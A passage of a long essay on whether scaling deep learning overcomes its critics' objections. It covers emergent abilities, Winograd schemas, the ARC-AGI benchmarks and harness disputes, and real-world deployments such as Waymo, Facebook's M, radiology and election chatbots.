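They found the same split in a pretrained language model, though by an indirect method. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, to random values and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to 0% because they did not give answers in the required form, while others scored 25% or more. A version three times as large reached at least about 25% every time. Since guessing gives 25%, much of the difference between copies was in whether they had learned how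 to answer a multiple-choice question, not in how well they knew the subject matter.

A third experiment tested whether networks learn rules. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every training question fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut based on word order. Deeper networks were more consistent in which rule they applied. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the shortcut. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, which means that they followed neither rule consistently.

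### Predicting abilities from smaller models

If researchers could predict an ability from smaller models, it would no longer be emergent in Wei's sense. They have had the most success predicting average scores over many tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposes a formula that links a model's loss to this average, but leaves predicting scores on individual tasks to future work.

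Performance on individual tasks has proved much harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that scores closely followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so a good fit among small models may not hold under slightly different conditions.

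One way to get more information from small models is to give them extra help. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a method with four steps:

1. Take several models that are too weak to do a task when given a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each of them on different amounts of data for that task. With this training, the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would.
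3. Fit a formula for how the loss at which the ability appears depends on the amount of fine-tuning data.
4. Extend the formula down to almost no data, to estimate when a model will manage the task from its prompt alone.

The method can use a model that still scores at chance, where ordinary curve-fitting has no trend to extrapolate. But it requires training data for the task, so developers cannot use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

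Smoother scoring has also helped, as Schaeffer's account would suggest. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. By using the probabilities that the small models gave to answers, the researchers made results on five well-known tests more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computing power of the full-size runs. They were predicting which collection of text would produce the better large model, which is easier than predicting when a model will first be able to do something.

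In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether these abilities appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published that October, describes emergent abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scaling and notes the disagreement.

### What a failure shows about later models

Many critics of deep learning supported their case with tasks that the networks of the day could not do. Because some abilities appear only in larger models, it was risky to conclude from these failures that such networks would never succeed. The clearest example is the Word in Context task, on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be that GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and proposed building a large model that reads in both. PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional approach and about eight times as much training computation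 as GPT-3.

The risk exists whether or not Schaeffer is right. If a jump is real, it is hard to predict from the scores of smaller models. If it comes from the scoring, a model may already be improving even while its score stays at zero. A critic could check for such progress with a smoother measure. Finding none would be some evidence that the ability is far off, but not proof, since Du's models also showed no progress on the exams until their loss fell to 2.2.

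New abilities in larger models are weaker evidence against arguments about how a network learns than against arguments based on low scores. Marcus's proof that his copying network could not learn the last digit is based on how training adjusts each weight, so the appearance of abilities in other models does not refute it.

The emergence of some abilities in larger models is not evidence that any other particular ability will appear. Researchers call an ability emergent only after some model has shown it, so a list of emergent abilities leaves out every task on which larger models have made no progress. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM did no better than chance. They saw these as candidates for future emergence, but warned that models might never do well on tasks very unlike anything in their training data. An ability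 could also appear and then stop improving before it was good enough to use.

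## Puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI

Some critics tried to write test questions that almost anyone could answer but that a program could not answer from memory, because the questions were unlike anything in its training data.

### A pin, a carrot and a suitcase

In a 2015 article on common sense in AI, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People answer at once, using knowledge of hard and soft things that they rarely put into words. Marcus repeated the question in his 2018 paper and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

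A single question like this makes a poor test. A program that guesses will be right half the time, and once the question is famous, its answer is all over the web. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed a more careful design in 2011, which he developed with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They called their questions Winograd schemas, after an example that Terry Winograd published in 1972. One of the best known reads:

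*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?*

The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Because only that word changes, a crude rule such as "choose the first thing mentioned" gets exactly one of the two versions right and scores 50% overall. Grammar does not help, because both a trophy and a suitcase can be big or small. The reader seems to need to know that things fit only into containers larger than themselves.

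In 2018, two researchers at Google, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, replaced the pronoun in each schema with each candidate and checked which sentence a language model gave a higher probability. This method got about 64% of the schemas right. By 2019, models trained further on similar questions scored above 90%, and GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020 without that extra training.

Memorisation explains little of GPT-3's score. OpenAI found that 132 of the 273 schemas had appeared in some form in the model's training text, but it did only slightly worse on the rest. GPT-3 was weaker on WinoGrande, a newer and much larger set of similar questions, where it scored 78% against 94% for people. Later models closed most of that gap too. Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern helped write a 2022 paper entitled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

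The designers had assumed that a program would need common sense to choose between the two sentences. Ordinary text evidently contains enough information about trophies and suitcases for a good predictor to choose correctly. Some people would call that learning common sense from text and others would call it a way around the test, and no one can tell from the scores alone which description is right.

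### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that tests like these measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weighting, his formula amounts to this:

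intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from millions, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The definition therefore treats data hunger as a lack of intelligence, not just an engineering inconvenience. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet measured its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find. He used it as a guide for designing a test.

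That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It is designed to keep the formula's denominator roughly equal for people and machines. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, and solving it requires no knowledge beyond what psychologists think children have very early, such as what an object is, how to count and how shapes relate in space.

In one of the public puzzles, every input is a grid of three squares by three, and every output is nine by nine. One of its five examples looks like this, with Y for yellow and dots for black:

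```
input        output

Y . Y        Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .        . . . . . . . . .
. Y .        . Y . . . . . Y .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . Y . Y . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . Y . . . .
```

Each yellow square in the input has become a small copy of the whole input, and each black square has become an empty block. A solver might first guess that the output is the input enlarged three times, but that would turn each yellow square into a solid yellow block. The other examples have different colours and patterns but follow the same rule. The test input has six orange squares, so the answer has six small orange copies and three empty blocks. The solver must get all 81 squares right.

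### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

For five years, methods that were succeeding elsewhere did poorly on the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles, using a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. That figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the non-profit that Chollet and entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

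ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its errors.

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI stated that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The public training puzzles are meant for that use, and the private test puzzles had different rules. But critics could point out that people pass without such practice, and that Chollet's definition of intelligence counts practice against a system. OpenAI later sold a different o3 model with less computing power available, so users could not expect the same results.

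Still, a jump from 5% to 76% within a year was far larger than any gain from bigger pretrained models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the jump to reasoning at the time of use, and adds that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. That counts against the version of the scaling hypothesis in which pretraining alone is enough.

### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids as the earlier test, but its rules take several steps to apply. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people, who took about five minutes on a typical puzzle, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1. At least two people solved each puzzle the foundation kept. The best team in that year's contest scored 24%, using a network of 4 billion weights trained on artificial puzzles.

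Leading companies' models improved faster. In late 2025 the firm Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and correct its errors. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, one observer objected that this method might be useless outside ARC, and Poetiq replied that only the solver was specialised and the larger system behind it was general. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

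Some of this progress may have come from training on most kinds of possible puzzles instead of learning to adapt to new ones. A company can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation thinks something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, in its reasoning on one puzzle, translated the number 3 into green and 6 into magenta. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much that raised its score.

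### Games without instructions

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, was meant to make such preparation harder. Released in March 2026, it consists of 135 small games, only 25 of them public. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. A model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

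In one public game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what the keys do and then realise that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. In these games, later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many moves a player makes, because a program that tries everything will eventually win some games by luck. For each level that a model completes, the formula is:

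level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% on that level. The test stops a model that uses more than five times as many moves as the person, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Only moves within the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first two levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 20% for the game.

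At first, "human moves" meant the second-best result among about ten players. In April 2026 the foundation changed this to the median among players who completed the level, because one lucky choice by a strong player could distort the standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, so that one weak level would not ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

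### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. In its data on the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games are harder than the public ones.

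The human standard therefore reflects the performance of a panel, and the median excludes everyone who gave up on a level. An average member of the public would score well below 100%, so a model's score of 100% is more impressive than the phrase "human level" suggests. The high standard does little to excuse the low scores of models in early 2026, since most people got at least some way into most of the games.

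No leading model reached 1% at launch. Under the revised scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why the next models did no better. Usually a model identified what a key did but could not use that to work out the game. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and detected the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the old arcade game with a bat and a ball. Sometimes a model won a level with the wrong theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while misinterpreting what a click did, then repeated the mistake and never passed the second level.

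These are good examples of what the critics meant by brittleness. The models had learned an enormous amount about games, and they made mistakes in a new one because they relied on that knowledge.

### From under 1% to 100%

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then argued that the test had handicapped its model through the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back.

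The official harness carried the model's written reply from one turn to the next but discarded its hidden reasoning. A model could leave itself notes, but it had to work out again anything it had not written down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of turning on two features the company sells to all its customers. One keeps the reasoning between turns, and the other summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This does not show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from the harder private games.

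Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of it, but said companies could use general settings that any user can switch on, if they report the settings and their cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The foundation now publishes results from both a standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses each company's own memory features.

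| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score came from the provider adapter. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 did best.

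Running the model on these games is expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9% and $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%. The better run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's formula counts experience but not money, so the cost matters more for practical use than for his definition.

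With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person, and it acknowledged that this was wrong.

### Model or harness?

Constantin (2026) stated one objection in a title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. There is good evidence that harnesses matter. When researchers at Duke University built one for a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the company Impossible Research and two universities, reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had the models write each game's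 rules as a program, test it against what happened and plan their moves inside it. They reran games with scores below 80 using a stronger model and kept the higher score. This makes the result generous, and the public games are the easier ones, but the models' weights were unchanged.

The provider adapter helps the model without giving it any strategy for the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as a human player does. A person who forgot the reasoning behind every move would also play badly. The adapter is therefore fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

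Memory alone cannot explain the result either. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features in July and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. Most of the improvement between July and September must have come from the model.

In its notes, which give some idea of what had changed, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built symbolic models of the games, as he had long recommended. He thought nobody knew how robust this ability was.

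He has a point about symbols, since Astra did well by writing down explicit rules and variables. But he expected that engineers would have to add machinery for this to a network, whereas here a language model wrote the notation itself. The published evidence supports his view of what good reasoning requires more than his view of what networks can learn.

### Small models that fail and small models that don't

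Many smaller models still score under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, although they do well on the two earlier tests. ARC Prize lists these results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small almost matches Sonnet 5.5 on the grid puzzles but scores far below it on the games. The smaller models may have learned to solve ARC-like grids from large numbers of practice puzzles without gaining much general ability to adapt. If so, their ARC-AGI-2 scores exaggerate how well they generalise, as the foundation suspected.

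The table can't show whether adapting to new games takes a very large network, because the companies' smaller models have fewer weights and usually get less training too. It also mixes results from both harnesses, and a single model's score can differ by nearly 50 points between them.

Results from the foundation's 2026 contest, which limited hardware and barred internet access, suggest that method matters a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It used an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit the hardware. In the games, it tested guesses with short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. GPT-3 had almost the same number of weights, 175 billion, but scored 0% on the much easier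 ARC-AGI-1. Between 2020 and 2026, better training and better use of the model thus achieved what adding weights was expected to achieve. Much of that training is still scaling, because it involves more data and more reinforcement learning.

Far smaller networks can also do surprisingly well on the grids. ARC Prize reports that one with about 7 million weights, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the examples in about a thousand puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, by searching for short programs.

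These systems deserve credit under Chollet's definition because they had so little experience to learn from. But his definition also averages over many tasks, and these systems can do only one. GPT-4o scored 5%, but it could also translate French and write computer code.

### Moving the goalposts

With ARC-AGI-2 nearly solved and ARC-AGI-3 solved under one harness, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether models can invent new ideas. People who think that critics never admit defeat can cite this succession of tests as evidence. If critics decide that every test a model passes didn't measure intelligence after all, no result could count against them.

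The complaint is fair when somebody changes what passing a test was supposed to mean. Levesque offered the Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, so success was meant to be strong evidence of thinking. When models succeeded, few of the people who had promoted the schemas concluded that the models were thinking. They decided that the test was weaker than they had thought. They may well be right, but if so, their earlier confidence in the test was a mistake, and the models' failures before 2018 showed less than they seemed to.

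ARC-AGI-3 is a better example of sound measurement. The foundation published the scoring rule and the human results before any model did well, and the change it made in April was small and slightly helped the models. It had described the series as a moving target and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a machine had general intelligence. Chollet claimed in March that a truly general system would be able to solve the games, because ordinary people can. A model that fails such a test is not general, but one that passes may still lack other abilities. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on tasks taken from Epoch AI's daily work, neither model met the company's standard for its own employees.

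A series of this kind is biased toward low initial scores, however. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and machines cannot, so each new version will start with a large gap as long as any such tasks remain. Low scores at launch show that a gap exists, but not how wide it is across everything people do. How long each gap lasts is more informative. The gap on ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, from 2019 until o3. Models passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months of its release. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

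## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Products, unlike the ARC games, have to handle whatever their customers and surroundings produce. In the 2010s several products built on deep learning fell well short of what their makers had promised, and people who didn't follow AI research noticed.

### Cars without steering wheels

In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years. It planned to supply the car in high volumes to taxi and ride-sharing services, according to *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016). Ford had decided against a car that drives itself until it needs help, because its engineers could not find a way to keep drivers alert enough to take over. Ford missed its date, as did General Motors, which had promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2019 (AEI, *Your Autonomous Vehicle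 Ride Might Take a While*).

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* recounts that in February 2018 he said the trip would probably happen in "three months, six months at the outside". Tesla missed both deadlines. Musk later admitted that a general solution that works well everywhere was "extremely difficult to achieve", as quoted in Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*.

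The hard part of self-driving was building a car that could go wherever a customer might want. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but it covered only parts of Phoenix, a sunny city.

### Facebook's M

Facebook launched M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in 2015. Users could ask it to do almost anything, including book restaurants and flights or argue with their cable company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the software drafted replies for contractors to review. If a draft made sense, the contractor sent it, which gave the software positive feedback. If not, the contractor wrote a better reply, which the software could learn from. Facebook hoped that after enough corrections the software would no longer need the contractors.

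Facebook's assistant M never learned to work without people, who reportedly handled more than 70% of its requests. Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot* quotes one of the project's leaders, who said that the team sometimes guessed full automation would take three or five years, "but maybe it's 10 years or more". Facebook closed M on January 19, 2018, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018). M never left testing. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) put the number of testers at about 2,000, while other accounts go as high as 10,000.

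Messenger had 1.2 billion users. If each had sent M one request a day and the software had handled 99% of them, the contractors would still have had to answer 12 million requests a day.

### The radiology forecast

Late in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

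Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures, so a program that read every image perfectly would not do their whole job. That part of the mistake had nothing to do with brittleness, but reading images also proved harder in hospitals than in published tests. A network can lose accuracy when it is used in a hospital with different machines, as in the earlier example of the portable X-ray machine. Many programs also detect only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist is supposed to notice anything wrong, including diseases that rarely appear in the training images.

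### The long tail

Self-driving cars, assistants and medical programs all face what engineers call a long tail: many situations that are each rare but together come up often. Vice's *We Were Promised Self-Driving Cars. Where Are They?* mentions other drivers' hand gestures and a moon that looks like a yellow traffic light.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, and it fails at any kind that is missing from its training data. A company that collects a million miles of data will find only about 95 kinds, and its car will fail about once every 11,000 miles. Ten million miles of data will include about 632 kinds, and the car will fail about once every 27,000 miles, so ten times as much data makes it only about two and a half times as reliable.

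Even the worse of these cars would complete a 100-mile demonstration without trouble 99 times out of 100. But a fleet of them driving a million miles a week would fail about 90 times a week. This helps explain why executives who had seen impressive test drives were so wrong about dates. People, by contrast, can deal with most odd situations the first time they meet them, so they don't need to have seen all 1,000.

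Longer tasks are also harder because each step is another chance to make a mistake, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A program that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time.

### Robotaxis in 2026

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operated in 15 American cities by November 2026. It was providing more than half a million rides a week.

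The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has compared these cars with human drivers. The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them to the police.

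Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate of about 4 for people driving in the same areas and years. With only 64 crashes, luck could easily have moved Waymo's rate by a quarter in either direction, but that would not close the gap. The researchers' judgements about which crashes to exclude were subjective, but they would have had to wrongly exclude more than 130 to erase the difference. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

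Waymo's own figures cover 270 million miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Empty cars may account for some of that difference, because they have nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger. But empty cars cannot explain why Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

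Waymo's cars, which depend on neural networks, now seem to crash less often than human drivers on city streets, even counting rare situations. This is strong evidence against the view that such networks would always be too brittle to drive. It is much weaker evidence for scaling language models, because Waymo also relies on laser sensors, detailed maps and years of engineering specific to driving.

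### What crash rates leave out

Crash statistics do not include cars that stop and wait for help. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked many intersections. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is safe. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

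The power cut showed how much the service depended on people its passengers never saw. Brooks also describes an app through which Waymo pays people around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. M's contractors hid much more of its software's weakness because they could write the whole reply. Still, a record of successful rides reflects the performance of both the car and its helpers, and outsiders cannot tell how often the helpers step in.

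The power cut also showed the risk that a thousand cars with the same software could make the same mistake in the same hour, which human drivers rarely do.

Waymo's cars had more serious trouble on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides in other states. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents had already led to a pause in May. According to the state, the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had made corrections.

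Nobody was hurt, but this is close to what critics meant by brittleness, because most drivers recognise a closed road. The published safety figures did not reveal this weakness. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study, and Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. A low crash rate shows reliability only in the places where a company has chosen to run its system.

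The evidence that driverless cars are safe comes from the most successful company, Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, but could not say whether that was many or few for the distance driven. General Motors suspended Cruise's service in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle, and disbanded it in December 2024. Reporting may improve, since the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader data requirements and standards for remote staff.

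### Why code and mathematics came first

Language models have made their most impressive practical progress in programming and mathematics. By late 2026, coding agents (models that can edit files, run programs and read the results) often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hobbyists were using them to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This used to take volunteer teams years, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

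AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was proved in November, also with AI.

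A computer can check the work in both video game decompilation and mathematics. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) points out that an agent decompiling a game can compile its version and compare the result with the original. A small program can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, if the proof is written in a suitable formal language.

First, an agent can correct its mistakes before they spread. An agent that makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 steps finishes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. If tests catch nine out of ten errors and the agent repairs them, the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000 steps, and the agent finishes the task 90% of the time.

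Checking also makes unreliable attempts useful when a system can try many times, which a driverless taxi cannot do at a junction. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and the checker will identify the valid proof.

Finally, a checker can score millions of attempts during reinforcement learning, without waiting for a person or for events in the world.

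The proof of an open problem is very good evidence that a model can go beyond its examples, because the proof cannot have been in the training data. It is little evidence about brittleness, because a published proof does not show how many attempts failed. It can also hide human contributions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof but objected that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

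A check also covers only what someone thought to specify, so a program can pass all its tests and still do something its users did not want. Much paid work has no complete test, which may be one reason the best models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### Chatbots and polling places

Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft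 said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

If errors were independent, a 14% error rate would give a voter who asked five questions about an even chance of getting at least one wrong answer. These questions are far easier for a person to understand than Yang–Mills theory, but the answers vary by place and change between elections. Marcus's eighth concern was that deep learning presumes a stable world, as a model does when it repeats last year's deadline. Looking up the current rules would help, but the model would still have to find the right page and detect whether it is out of date.

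A proof checker cannot detect that a chatbot has given a polling place's old address. Voters can check the address with the local election office, but if they have to do that every time, they gain little from asking the chatbot first.

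## What experts said, from 2012 to 2026

Some people who followed neural networks were not surprised when driverless cars missed their deadlines. Marcus, a psychologist commenting on another field, wrote in the New Yorker in November 2012 that deep learning was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. The Toronto group had won the ImageNet contest weeks earlier. Marcus said Hinton had built a better ladder, but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. Five years later, some of the people who had developed deep learning were voicing doubts too.

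### Doubts from inside the field

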